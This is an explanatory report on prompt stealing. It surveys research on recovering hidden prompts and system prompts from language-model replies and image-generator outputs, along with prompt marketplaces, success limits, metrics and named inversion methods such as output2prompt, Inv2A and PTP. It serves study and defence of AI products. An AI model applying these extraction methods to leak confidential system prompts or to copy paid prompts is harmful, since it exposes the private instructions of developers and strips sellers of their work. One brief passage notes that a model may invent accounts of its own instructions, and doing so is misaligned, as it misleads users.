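# Prompt stealing attacks on language and image models, and how they differ from image replication

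## What a prompt is and why people try to recover one

A prompt is the text that someone gives a generative AI model to steer its output, which is text from a language model or a picture from a text-to-image model. The output is often shared more widely than the prompt. People who sell prompts display the pictures but withhold the prompts that produced them, and companies offer chatbots to the public without showing the standing instructions that shape the replies. Prompt stealing means working out a hidden prompt, or one that works as well, from the model's output. Image replication only requires a prompt that produces a similar picture, even if the original is a photograph that never had a prompt.

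How much an output reveals about its prompt depends on how the model uses the prompt, and language and image models use prompts quite differently.

### From prompt to text

A prompt is the text from which a language model starts generating. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then chooses the next token by drawing a random number, which is called sampling. A draw between 0 and 0.44 gives "all", a draw between 0.44 and 0.77 gives "the", and so on. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the token after that. If "all" was chosen, "the" now has a probability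 of 0.77.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PRSA*, a study of stealing text prompts, write the same process as a product. With p for the prompt, x for what the user types and y₁ to yₘ for the tokens of the output:

P(y | p, x) = P(y₁ | p, x) × P(y₂ | p, x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | p, x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The prompt p appears in every factor, so every word of the output carries some trace of it. The trace is noisy because one prompt gives different texts on different runs, and a short text fits many prompts. For example, "Paris" is a good reply to thousands of questions.

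The probabilities hold much more information than the single token sampled from them, because the full list has an entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, and each entry can shift with the wording of the prompt. Morris and Zhao (2023) found in *Language Model Inversion* that these lists contain a surprising amount of information about the preceding text. Some providers return the whole list, some return only the few most likely tokens or the probability of a token the customer asks about, and some return only the sampled text.

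Many products add hidden text before the user's message. Jurafsky and Martin define a system prompt as the first instruction to the model, which sets its task or role and the overall tone, and which the software "silently" places before anything the user types. In their minimal example, the system prompt tells the model to be a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and to answer concisely and correctly. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model receives these instructions along with the question.

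A system prompt can also override a user's instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command among OpenAI, developers and users, in which the model should follow the higher authority when instructions conflict. An odd refusal may therefore come from an instruction that the user cannot read.

### From prompt and seed to image

Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image systems are diffusion models. Their developers take pictures, add random noise step by step, and train a neural network to predict the noise so that the process can run backwards. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, write the generation of an image, for a fixed model, as

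I = G(p, s)

where I is the image, p the prompt and s the seed, a number that fixes the random starting point. Inside G, four things happen:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers.
2. A random number generator turns the seed into a block of pure noise.
3. The network removes noise from the block over many steps, and the encoded prompt guides each step.
4. A decoder turns the result into pixels. Stable Diffusion does its denoising on a compressed version of the picture, for instance a 64 × 64 grid for an image of 512 × 512 pixels.

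The guidance in the third step comes from cross-attention. At each step, the model gives every location in the unfinished picture a weight for each token of the prompt. It mixes the encoded tokens according to those weights, and the result influences what appears at that location. Some words mostly affect one part of the image, while others affect all of it.

The same model, settings, prompt and seed produce the same picture. A different seed starts the denoising from different noise, which can change the layout, pose and background. Mächtle and colleagues note that two images from one prompt can look entirely distinct to a human observer. The picture depends on both the prompt and the seed, a number the thief normally does not know, so a correct guess at the prompt may still produce a picture that looks wrong.

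### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

Most methods for recovering a prompt need to check automatically whether two texts, two pictures, or a text and a picture match. They usually do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a picture of a treehouse has the embedding (3, 4), the caption "a house in a tree" has (4, 3), and the caption "a bowl of soup" has (−4, 3).

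Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. Each of the three lists has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². For the picture and the first caption, the result is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96. For the picture and the soup, it is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the score, so both results would be the same if the picture's embedding were (6, 8).

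The comparison only works if texts and images share one embedding space. OpenAI's CLIP model provides this because its developers trained it on captioned pictures to give a picture and a fitting text similar embeddings. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder in step 1, and people trying to recover prompts use CLIP to score their guesses. Deng, Li and colleagues argue in *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy* that CLIP's text-to-image scores are a poor guide to the stylistic part of a prompt, because its training texts mostly describe tangible objects and seldom abstract qualities such as style.

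### Subject and modifiers

That stylistic part is often what people pay for. Prompts for image models tend to start with a subject, which describes what the picture shows, followed by modifiers that set the style, medium, lighting or artist. One prompt that Deng and colleagues reproduce has the subject "a futuristic exterior mass effect and bladerunner building". Its comma-separated modifiers include "large pipes" and "metal cladding wall", then "backlit" and "shadow play" for the lighting, and end with the names of two artists, Eddie Mendoza and Syd Mead.

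The line between subject and modifiers is a convention. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) splits each prompt at its commas and counts the first phrase as the subject. That rule makes the pipes a modifier, even though they are objects in the picture. The rough division is still useful because the subject is often easier to guess than the modifiers. Anyone who looks at the image can write "futuristic building", but the artists' names are much harder to infer.

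Modifiers also strongly affect the image. When Shen and colleagues removed them from a prompt for a treasure chest, Stable Diffusion produced a chest without the stylisation and fine detail of the original. CISPA's *Prompt stealing* (2024) quotes Xinyue Shen as saying that without a modifier for the style, "the results tend to be arbitrary".

### The trade in prompts

Finding modifiers that work takes trial and error, and each trial can cost money. Shen and colleagues mention that the designers of a logo for OctoSQL, an open-source software project, spent about $30 on queries to the image model DALL-E 2. Buying a finished prompt can save someone that search.

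On PromptBase, the best-known prompt marketplace, customers browse sample images and buy the prompts used to make the ones they like. Zou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models*, describes how sellers typically make a listing. The seller writes a template with a gap for the subject, fills it with several different subjects, runs each version through a named model such as DALL-E 3, and posts the pictures. The buyer gets the template and inserts their own subject to make images in the same style. Listings for language-model prompts are much the same, but have a description and an example of input and output instead of pictures. Yang and colleagues found such prompts selling for up to $20.

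The sums have been small. In PromptBase's early days, prompts sold for $1.99 to $5 and the site kept 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *A new online marketplace sells prompts for DALL-E 2 and GPT-3*. Shen and colleagues later used the sales figures that PromptBase discloses for each seller to estimate that the top 50 sellers had sold about 45,000 prompts for $186,525 over nine months in 2022. That comes to about $4 per prompt and $3,700 per seller.

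Prices seem to have barely moved since. Deng and colleagues, who consulted PromptBase in 2025, give an average listed price of $3.99. According to the *Prompbase* entry in G2's software directory, the site has over 310,000 prompts for text, images and video, and still takes a 20 percent commission, except on sales through a seller's own link. The number of listings doesn't show how many prompts sell, and papers on prompt stealing still cite the 2022 estimate for revenue, as Mächtle and colleagues did in 2025. Deng and colleagues also cite a market of about $222 million for prompt engineering in 2023, but that figure comes from a market report covering software and services and is of little use for estimating what individual prompts earn.

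### Who wants a hidden prompt, and what they can see

Money is one motive among several, and the people with other motives often have different evidence to work from.

| Who | What they want | What they can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer avoiding payment | A prompt or template on sale | The public samples and the model's name |
| Competitor | The behaviour of a rival's app | Replies to a limited number of their own queries, often without the model's version |
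| Eavesdropper | Another user's prompt | A single output |
| Researcher | The instructions a product really runs on | Replies to their own queries, any published version, sometimes next-token probabilities |
| Investigator | The origin of a particular text or image | That one output, and perhaps the original prompt if its owner cooperates |

For a would-be buyer, stealing a $3.99 prompt saves money only if the theft costs less than that. Deng and colleagues calculate that a $30 monthly subscription to the image generator Midjourney, used around the clock, yields 5,220 images at roughly $0.006 each, so a thief could generate 665 test images before buying the prompt became cheaper. This understates the cost for someone who wouldn't otherwise subscribe, because they must pay the full $30 even for one prompt and would have to steal about eight a month to save money. On these numbers, bulk theft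 for resale makes more sense than stealing to avoid a single purchase.

A competitor has more to gain, since a prompt may be most of what distinguishes one app from another built on the same model. Yang and colleagues point to the GPT Store, where people offer versions of ChatGPT customised with their own prompts. Such apps often allow a few free queries, which a rival can choose carefully. The eavesdropper cannot choose the queries. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers a system that runs a model across several parties' machines, where the last machine handles the output of a prompt that its operator never sees. The risk there is to the user's privacy, and the prompt may have no market value.

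Researchers have a more legitimate reason to recover prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) presents prompt recovery as a matter of accountability as well as security. For instance, OpenAI has committed to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but outsiders can hardly check this without some view of the messages. Publishing prompts only partly helps outsiders check them. On its *System prompts* page, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current Claude model, used in some chats with web search turned off, and states that other chats use unpublished versions.

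The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran into this gap when he compared two published versions in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The newer version no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation. When he asked the model about the tool, it described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to extra blocks of instructions outside the published core. This is weak evidence because models can make up accounts of their own instructions, but it fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

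Nearly everyone in the table has black-box access, meaning they see a model's inputs and outputs, or only its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal values. Anyone can have white-box access to an openly released model such as Stable Diffusion and run as many trials as their hardware allows, but the prompt and seed behind a given picture stay hidden. An investigator may not even know which model was used. If they have only an image from the internet, they may first have to establish whether a model made it, and therefore whether there is a prompt to recover.

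## Four goals: the same words, the same behaviour, a reusable template or a similar picture

People who work backwards from an output to a prompt may have any of four goals. Some want the prompt's original wording. Others need only a prompt that makes a language model behave the same way, a template that works for new subjects, or a picture much like the one they already have. Researchers have called all of these prompt stealing, but a method that does well at one can fail badly at another, so a claim that someone stole a prompt is hard to interpret unless it specifies the goal.

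The goals are easier to tell apart as formulas. Below, p* is the target prompt, p is any candidate prompt, sim measures similarity, and τ is the lowest score that counts as similar enough.

### What counts as success

Prompt recovery means finding the target prompt itself. Several prompts could usually have led to an output o, so the best an attacker can do is name the most probable one:

p̂ = argmaxₚ P(p | o)

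P(p | o) is the probability that p was the prompt, given that the model returned o, and argmaxₚ picks the p that makes this probability largest. Bayes' rule splits it into parts:

P(p | o) = P(o | p) × P(p) / P(o)

P(o | p) is the probability that prompt p produces output o. P(p), the prior, is how likely anyone was to write that prompt. P(o) is the same for every candidate prompt, so it doesn't affect the choice.

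Leaving out the prior changes the goal. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) took known answers and searched for ten-token questions that would make a small Llama model give them. When the search maximised only P(o | p), it often found gibberish that no person would have typed but that made the answer more probable than the real question did. Earlier researchers had called such a string an "evil twin" of the real prompt. With the prior included, a sampling method found readable questions, though these made the answer slightly less probable.

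An evil twin is worthless for prompt recovery, but it can be a perfectly good result in functional copying, where the aim is a prompt p such that

sim(F(p, x), F(p*, x)) ≥ τ for enough inputs x

F(p, x) is the language model's output when the prompt is p and the user types x. Whoever judges the attack must choose what proportion counts as "enough", for instance 95 percent of the inputs that customers really type. Yang and colleagues define the goal for a single pair, the sample input and output that a seller displays, because that may be all the thief can see. However, a stolen prompt that matches this pair may still fail on other inputs. In their example, a prompt for advertising copy has a gap for the product, and a stolen version that mentions smartphones may match the sample perfectly but fail on laptops. Their method therefore has a separate step that removes words too close to the user's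 input.

Template stealing has the same structure, with the subject of a picture in place of the user's input. If t is a template and t(c) is the prompt with subject c in the gap, the thief wants a t such that

sim(G(t(c), s), G(t*(c), s′)) ≥ τ for enough subjects c and seeds s and s′

where t* is the seller's template and sim mainly concerns style. Wu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Text-to-Image Models to Prompt Template Stealing*, give the thief two objectives: to reproduce the sample images when the subject stays the same, and to keep their style when it changes. The objectives can conflict. One of their sample pictures shows a woman with a golden sun, which the other pictures from the template lack. A prompt that includes "golden sun" comes closer to that one picture, but puts a sun into every later one. Deng and colleagues argue that such a prompt doesn't recover the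 economic value of the original, because marketplaces sell prompts for reuse.

In image replication, p only has to satisfy

sim(G(p, s), I) ≥ τ for enough seeds s

where I is the picture to match. The target prompt no longer appears in the formula, so I can be a photograph. What counts as enough depends on the use. Someone who needs one picture can try 20 seeds and keep the best result, so a success rate of one in 20 may do.

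Any prompt is allowed here, but knowing the target prompt p* doesn't guarantee success, because p* itself may fall short of τ with most seeds. A longer prompt that describes the position of everything in the picture could do better, even if it has none of the original wording.

### Why the exact words are harder to get

Suppose an attacker has one guess and knows every probability in the formulas above. After each output they name the most probable prompt. Their success rate is then the average, over all outputs, of the highest posterior probability:

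best possible success = Σₒ P(o) × maxₚ P(p | o)

*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) gives this formula for guessing any secret in one try. More computing power or a better algorithm cannot raise the limit, because the formula already assumes an attacker who makes the best use of the evidence.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A designer has used one of three prompts:

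- "a red fox in snow, oil painting", with a prior of 0.40
- "a fox in a snowy field, oil on canvas", with a prior of 0.35
- "winter fox, painted in oils", with a prior of 0.25

Suppose the model's pictures for the three prompts are indistinguishable. Seeing the picture then doesn't change the probabilities, so with one guess no method can beat choosing the red fox prompt, which is right 40 percent of the time. An attacker who picks at random in proportion to the priors is right 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5 percent of the time. With two guesses the limit rises to 75 percent. Someone who only wants the picture can use any of the three prompts and succeed every time.

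The limit rises if the pictures differ. Suppose "winter fox" produces a visible canvas border half the time and the other prompts never do. A border then appears in 12.5 percent of all pictures and identifies the prompt with certainty. In the other 87.5 percent, the red fox prompt is still the best guess and is right with probability 0.40 / 0.875, or about 0.457. The limit is now 0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 0.457 = 0.525. Replication becomes slightly harder, because "winter fox" now matches a borderless picture with only half of the seeds. Whether half is enough depends on the proportion of matching seeds someone has chosen to require.

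Both calculations use the same evidence and differ only in which guesses earn a reward. Prompt recovery rewards only p*, while the other goals reward every prompt that works well enough. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) describes g-leakage, a general framework for such calculations that can also reward an attacker for guessing a secret partially, approximately or within several tries.

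A correct guess doesn't always mean that the output leaked anything. *Self-Defense* (2024) explains that an attacker may guess a password because the system gives information away or because the user chose a weak one. Common modifiers make parts of image prompts similarly easy to guess. In the 61,467 Stable Diffusion prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, the modifier "artstation", the name of an art website, appears 46,357 times. If few prompts repeat it, an attacker who guesses "artstation" without looking at the picture is right about three times in four. A match on a rare phrase is therefore much stronger evidence of a leak than a match on a common modifier.

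Information theory gives another limit, this time in bits. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) derives it from Fano's inequality, a standard result on guessing from noisy evidence, for the case where all prompts are equally likely:

success ≤ (bits leaked + 1) / log₂(number of possible prompts)

The bits leaked are the mutual information between the prompt and whatever the attacker sees. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2¹⁵⁶ possible ten-token prompts. If what the attacker sees reveals 30 bits about the prompt, the success rate cannot exceed 31/156, or about 20 percent. This limit shows why a short reply is rarely enough to identify a long prompt, but it doesn't predict how often a real attack would work, because people don't write random tokens. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that prompts sharing more mutual information with their outputs were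 at greater risk.

### How access changes the limit

Standard transformer language models generally preserve the information in a prompt in their hidden states, the internal values from which they compute the next token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states in these models, meaning that exceptions have probability zero when a model starts from random weights and goes through ordinary training. They also made billions of comparisons between prompts across six models and found no two with the same hidden states. Exceptions can still arise if someone deliberately creates them, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, or if the numbers are coarsely rounded.

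*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to the full list of next-token probabilities. In principle, only one prompt is consistent with the exact list, so an attacker who sees it could succeed up to 100 percent of the time. The ambiguity comes from sampling. A text prompt's exposure therefore depends heavily on what the provider returns, and a study of attackers who see only text provides little evidence about attackers who see probabilities.

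The theorem guarantees that the information exists, but not that it is easy to extract. It applies only to language models. Someone trying to recover a prompt from an image has no comparable guarantee, and must separate the prompt's effect from that of an unknown seed.

### What follows from the choice of goal

Naseh, Thai and colleagues (2024) distinguish prompt recovery from image replication in *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images*. They describe prompt stealing as a closely related problem in which the attacker typically tries to reconstruct the original prompt. Their own prompt need not match the original word for word. They have a multimodal model write a prompt, compare the resulting picture with the target, and revise the prompt. Their targets include Getty Images stock photographs, which have no original prompt.

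The choice of goal affects what can serve as ground truth. Prompt recovery has one right answer, so anyone who has the original prompt can score an attempt against it. Functional copying has many right answers, but a copy's outputs on new inputs can be compared with the target prompt's, as long as someone can still run the target prompt. A fair test of template stealing uses subjects that the attacker hasn't seen, which is why Wu and colleagues hold back four of the nine images made from each template. In image replication the picture is the only reference, and if it is a photograph, there is no correct prompt to recover.

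The four goals also require different access. Next-token probabilities help greatly in recovering the exact words of a language model's prompt. Copying a prompt's behaviour takes at least one input-output pair, and more pairs rule out more wrong guesses. Wu and colleagues assume that a template thief has nine sample images, knows the name of the image model and can query it. Replicating an image can take only one picture and any capable image generator. Naseh and colleagues tried replicating pictures from one commercial generator with another.

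The main practical difference between the goals is how an attacker knows when to stop. Someone replicating a picture can generate an image, score it against the target, and stop when the score reaches the threshold τ. Someone recovering the exact prompt can't check a guess this way, because the original prompt is hidden. They have to rely on similar outputs or agreement between several guesses, and neither reliably distinguishes the original from a good paraphrase. Someone copying a prompt's behaviour or stealing a template can keep some samples for a final check, but a prompt that passes may still fail on an input or subject outside those samples.

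The harm also depends on the goal. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes that attackers who steal image prompts already have the images, so the loss is the practical and economic value of the prompts. Exact recovery may also expose private or confidential text that a functional copy might never contain. A functional copy can support a competing app, and a stolen template removes the reason to buy the original. Image replication harms whoever sells the picture, including photographers who never wrote a prompt. They can lose sales of stock photographs, which Naseh and colleagues price at $70 to $500 each.

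### Definitions that mix the goals

Not everyone keeps the line where Naseh and colleagues put it. Mächtle and colleagues define prompt stealing itself as minimising the distance between pictures:

p̂ = argminₚ L(G(p, s′), I)

where L is a distance, s′ is the seed the attacker uses, and I comes from a known model. By the terms used here, that is image replication, although their method is PromptPirate and their paper is about stealing prompts.

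With the original seed and settings, the target prompt reproduces the target picture exactly, so the distance between the two pictures is zero. Searching for a smaller distance can therefore lead towards the target prompt, although another prompt that produced the same picture would tie with it. With the wrong seed, image distance is a much weaker guide to the prompt. In the paper's example, an earlier method that ignored the seed returned "An alien" for a picture whose prompt was "A dog".

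Work on text mixes these goals too. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) define prompt inversion as finding any prompt whose response matches the observed one within a tolerance. That is much closer to functional copying on a single example than to recovery, yet the paper's full title includes the phrase "Near-Exact Prompt Reconstruction". They consider the other matching prompts useful because a developer who wants to block a harmful response needs to know every prompt that leads to it.

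Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) combine the goals in their definition in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. The attacker considers prompts whose outputs are similar to the target's on every test input, and looks for the one closest to the target prompt, p*. This is a sensible standard for someone evaluating an attack, but an attacker cannot measure closeness to a prompt they haven't seen. Deng and colleagues likewise use "functionality" to cover both a faithful prompt and a similar picture. In this report, fidelity means how close the recovered prompt is to the target prompt, and functionality means only how close its outputs are to the target outputs.

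### Measures and the goals they fit

Fidelity and functionality need separate scores, and a score that suits one may say little about the other. The usual measures are these:

| Measure | What it compares | Goal it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether two prompts are identical | Prompt recovery |
| BLEU | How many runs of one to four words two texts have in common | Prompt recovery, when wording matters |
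| METEOR | Matching words, with credit for synonyms and shared stems, and a penalty for scrambled order | Prompt recovery; functional copying if applied to outputs |
| Modifier overlap (Jaccard) | Two sets of modifiers | Recovery of an image prompt |
| Text-embedding similarity | The general meaning of two texts, by cosine similarity | Prompt recovery, loosely; functional copying if applied to outputs |
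| CLIP image similarity | The general content and look of two pictures, by cosine similarity | Image replication; template stealing, as a rough check |
| LPIPS | Features that a neural network detects at matching places in two pictures | Image replication, when layout matters |

Higher scores are better on every metric except LPIPS, which is a distance, so lower is better. Because CLIP is weak on style, Deng and colleagues evaluate template stealing with a model trained specifically to compare styles.

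The text measures can give very different scores to the same pair of prompts. Suppose the target prompt is "summarise the report in three bullet points" and the recovered prompt is "give a three point summary of the report". Exact match gives 0, and so does standard BLEU, because the two prompts don't share any run of three words. METEOR gives some credit for the matching words, and an embedding model would probably rate the prompts as close. The recovered prompt may be all that someone copying the behaviour needs, but it is weak evidence for someone trying to prove that a rival copied their text.

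Jaccard similarity is the number of items that appear in both sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, a target prompt might have the modifiers "backlit", "shadow play", "digital art" and "syd mead", and the recovered prompt might have "backlit", "digital painting", "syd mead", "8k" and "sharp focus". Two modifiers appear in both sets and seven appear in at least one, so the score is 2/7, or about 0.29. Shen and colleagues note that "digital art" and "digital painting" don't count as a match, even though they mean nearly the same. If they did, the score would be 3/6, or 0.50. The measure penalises wrong additions, such as "8k", as well as omissions.

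On real prompts, scores for modifier overlap and image similarity can differ widely. Shen and colleagues tested CLIP Interrogator, an open-source tool that builds a prompt from phrases that fit a picture. It scored 0.01 for modifier overlap and 0.77 for CLIP image similarity, while their own method, PromptStealer, scored 0.43 and 0.80. The image scores are close even though CLIP Interrogator recovered almost none of the modifiers, partly because the image score has a narrow range in practice. Even a plain caption of the picture scored 0.65. People saw a clearer difference, rating the similarity of CLIP Interrogator's pictures at 2.95 on a five-point scale and PromptStealer's at 4.45, though they rated results for only ten target images.

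Tan, Shen and colleagues found a similar gap for language models in *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts*. On prompts written by real users, their best method reached a METEOR score of 0.440 for outputs but only 0.253 for the prompts themselves. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because outputs and prompts are different kinds of text. But when they examined individual results, they also found that the method often reproduced the output well while adding details from the output to the recovered prompt that weren't in the original prompt.

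Some researchers now report the scores side by side. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports scores of 0.912 for image fidelity and 0.814 for prompt fidelity for its method, Prometheus, on real-world prompts. It separately assesses whether the prompts still work with a new subject. With separate results, a buyer, a seller and an investigator can each look at the one that concerns them, which a single success rate wouldn't allow.

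### The other meaning of replication

In research on image models, "replication" often refers instead to a model reproducing pictures from its own training data. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) count a generated image as replicated content if it contains an object that appears identically in a training image, apart from minor variations. They exclude similarity of style because they consider it too subjective.

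Image replication can happen without an attacker. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 prompts from real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared the resulting pictures with about 40 percent of the training set. Around 1,200 of the generated pictures, or 1.2 percent, scored high enough to be likely copies. The true rate is probably higher because the search covered less than half of the training data, although some matches were false alarms caused by simple textures.

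In image replication, a person has a picture and looks for a prompt that will produce something similar. In training-data replication, a user has a prompt and may get a near-copy of a picture they have never seen. Both can happen at once. The 2023 experiments suggest that very specific captions can lead a model to reproduce particular training images, so a prompt close to a stock photograph's original caption could reproduce the photograph if the model trained on it. The close match would then be due more to the model's memorization than to the attacker's skill in describing the picture. An investigator who finds two nearly identical AI pictures therefore shouldn't assume that one person stole the other's prompt, since both pictures may be copies of the same training image.

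## Recovering a language model's prompt

Methods for recovering a text prompt differ mainly in what the attacker can see. Someone who finds a model's reply on a web page has only the text. A customer of a model provider may also get next-token probabilities, and a company that runs some layers of a shared model handles its hidden states. Someone using a live app can also try to get it to print its own instructions. The share of prompts recovered exactly ranges from almost none to almost all across these situations.

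### Guessing from one reply

Sha and Zhang (2024) made an early attempt to recover prompts from text alone in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They asked ten frequent ChatGPT users what kinds of prompts they wrote, and found that most fell into three types. A direct prompt asks a question or sets a task. A role-based prompt also gives the model a part to play, such as an etymologist. An in-context prompt includes worked examples for the model to imitate.

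The attack starts from a single answer. A classifier built on BERT, a small language model for analysing text, estimates which type of prompt produced the answer. For a role-based prompt, a second classifier picks one of 15 roles. For an in-context prompt, a third classifier estimates how many examples the prompt contained. ChatGPT then suggests a question that could have led to the answer, and the attacker adds the estimated role or the estimated number of invented examples to it.

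The classifier identified the prompt type with an accuracy of 0.833 from ChatGPT's answers to questions in the RetrievalQA dataset, compared with 0.333 for random guessing. It reached 0.811 on another dataset, Alpaca-GPT4, which it was not trained on. On RetrievalQA, the average cosine similarity between the recovered and target prompts was 0.832 for direct prompts, 0.803 for role-based prompts and 0.501 for in-context prompts. The test was small, using 600 prompts in total, 500 of them for training.

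A similarity of about 0.83 still allows large differences between the recovered prompt and the target. One target prompt was a question about where movies find newborn babies, and whether the babies were fake or lent by their mothers. The recovered prompt was on the same topic but was a different question, about how films and television shows portray newborn babies.

The classifiers also helped less than their accuracy suggests. For role-based prompts, adding the role to ChatGPT's question raised the similarity from 0.785 to 0.803. For in-context prompts, adding invented examples raised the similarity between prompts from 0.450 to 0.501, but lowered the similarity between the resulting answers from 0.712 to 0.523.

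The role classifier seems to have relied on the answer's topic. It was right 73 percent of the time when the roles suited the questions, but only 8.7 percent when Sha and Zhang assigned roles at random, close to the 6.7 percent expected by chance. An answer about the history of a word suggests an etymologist whether or not the prompt mentioned one. A correctly guessed role is therefore weak evidence that the answer leaked anything about the prompt's wording.

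### Combining many replies

One reply reflects only part of its prompt, and another reply to the same prompt may reflect a different part. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) used this fact in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* to build output2prompt, an inverter, or a model that takes outputs and writes the prompt that probably led to them. Its training data are easy to make, because anyone who can query the target model can run known prompts through it and collect the replies.

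The team took 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M, a collection of about two million instructions, and sampled 64 outputs for each. Their main targets were the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. The base version only continues text, while the chat version was further trained to follow instructions. They built the inverter from T5, a pretrained model whose encoder processes one text and whose decoder writes another.

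Processing 64 outputs at once takes a lot of memory, because every token in an encoder normally attends to every other token. With n outputs of l tokens each, memory use grows with n²l². The team let tokens attend only to others in the same output, which reduces the growth to nl², and joined the encoded outputs before passing them to the decoder. Training then took four hours on one graphics card. Restricting attention reduced accuracy somewhat. The version with full attention recovered 25.0 percent of prompts exactly, compared with 21.1 percent for the restricted version.

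That 21.1 percent is for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, on new prompts from the same collection, compared with 41.0 percent for the base version. Sixty-four outputs seem to be about enough, since using 256 raised the chat version's BLEU score only from 56.8 to 57.7 out of 100.

The inverter did much worse on prompts unlike those in its training data. On prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, exact matches were close to zero and the BLEU score was 2.5. Exact matches also fell when the inverter was used on a new target model without retraining, to 9.0 percent on outputs from GPT-3.5 and 6.1 percent on those from Google's Gemma 2B.

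To recover system prompts, Zhang and colleagues sent four ordinary requests, such as asking an app for examples of questions it could answer, and collected 64 short outputs. They trained a separate inverter on synthetic system prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote from the names and descriptions of real apps in the GPT Store. On 29 real GPT Store prompts, the average cosine similarity was 0.899, but the BLEU score was only 6.4. The inverter mostly recovered the purpose of an app and little of the prompt's wording.

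Cosine similarity can be high even when the recovered prompt omits much of the original. The inverter tends to produce about 200 tokens regardless of the original's length. For a set of system prompts that averaged 433 tokens, its outputs averaged 204, yet the similarity was 0.974. Nazir and colleagues leave the measure out of their own results because scores on this task tend to be very high whatever the method.

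Some instructions don't affect ordinary replies. In one example from the output2prompt team, a system prompt tells the model to act as a historical analyst, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user enters the word "CHANGE". Someone who doesn't know the keyword will see only the historian's replies, and no inverter can recover the other role from them. Output2prompt may also miss worked examples inside a prompt. However, an app's owner would struggle to distinguish an attacker using output2prompt from a customer, whereas PRSA has to test its revised guesses on the target model.

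### Reusing the target model as an inverter

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* presents Inv2A, an inverter from November 2025. Its developers reasoned that a model that has learned how prompts lead to replies already holds much of the knowledge needed to recover a prompt from a reply. Feeding the reply back into the model isn't enough on its own, and gave a BLEU score of only 4.75 when they tried it with GPT-2.

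Inv2A adds a trained encoder in front of the target model. The encoder, taken from T5, turns a reply into a series of vectors, and a linear layer converts these into the format of the target model's token embeddings. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, then outputs the recovered prompt.

The developers first train the encoder to give similar vectors to replies from the same prompt and dissimilar vectors to replies from different prompts, which reduces the effect of sampling noise. They then train the encoder and the linear layer on replies paired with the prompts that produced them.

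Running the target model in this way requires its weights, so the attack is limited to open models and the many services built on them. The attack's developers point out that the companies behind Qwen and DeepSeek publish model weights while also running public chat services, so an attacker can collect replies from the service and recover the prompt on their own hardware.

In tests on eight datasets of user prompts, Inv2A recovered 10.43 percent of the prompts exactly from one reply by Llama 2 7B Chat, while output2prompt recovered 3.99 percent. GPT-4o recovered 4.28 percent after seeing only four examples of replies and their prompts, so a trained inverter doesn't always beat a capable general model.

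System prompts were much harder to recover. With eight replies for each, Inv2A recovered two out of 500 exactly (0.40 percent), although the average cosine similarity was 0.928. Exact matches were also rarer when the developers reused the encoder on other models without retraining it. Across the eight datasets of user prompts, the rate was 1.70 percent on Llama 3 8B and 0.90 percent on Qwen2 7B.

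### Generating text backwards

Previous-token prediction, or PTP, is a method from July 2026 that also uses a single reply but doesn't need the target model's weights. Suhail and colleagues train a new language model to write text in reverse order. The procedure has four steps:

1. The attacker takes every token in the target model's vocabulary and has the model continue from it, up to a length of 256 tokens.
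2. They reverse the order of the tokens in each text and train a new model from scratch on the results. "The capital of France is Paris" becomes "Paris is France of capital The", so the new model learns what tends to come before a given word.
3. They fine-tune it on a few hundred real prompts, each joined to the target model's reply and then reversed. Each example now runs from the end of a reply to the start of its prompt.
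4. Given an unfamiliar reply, the new model takes it in reverse and continues past its beginning into the prompt.

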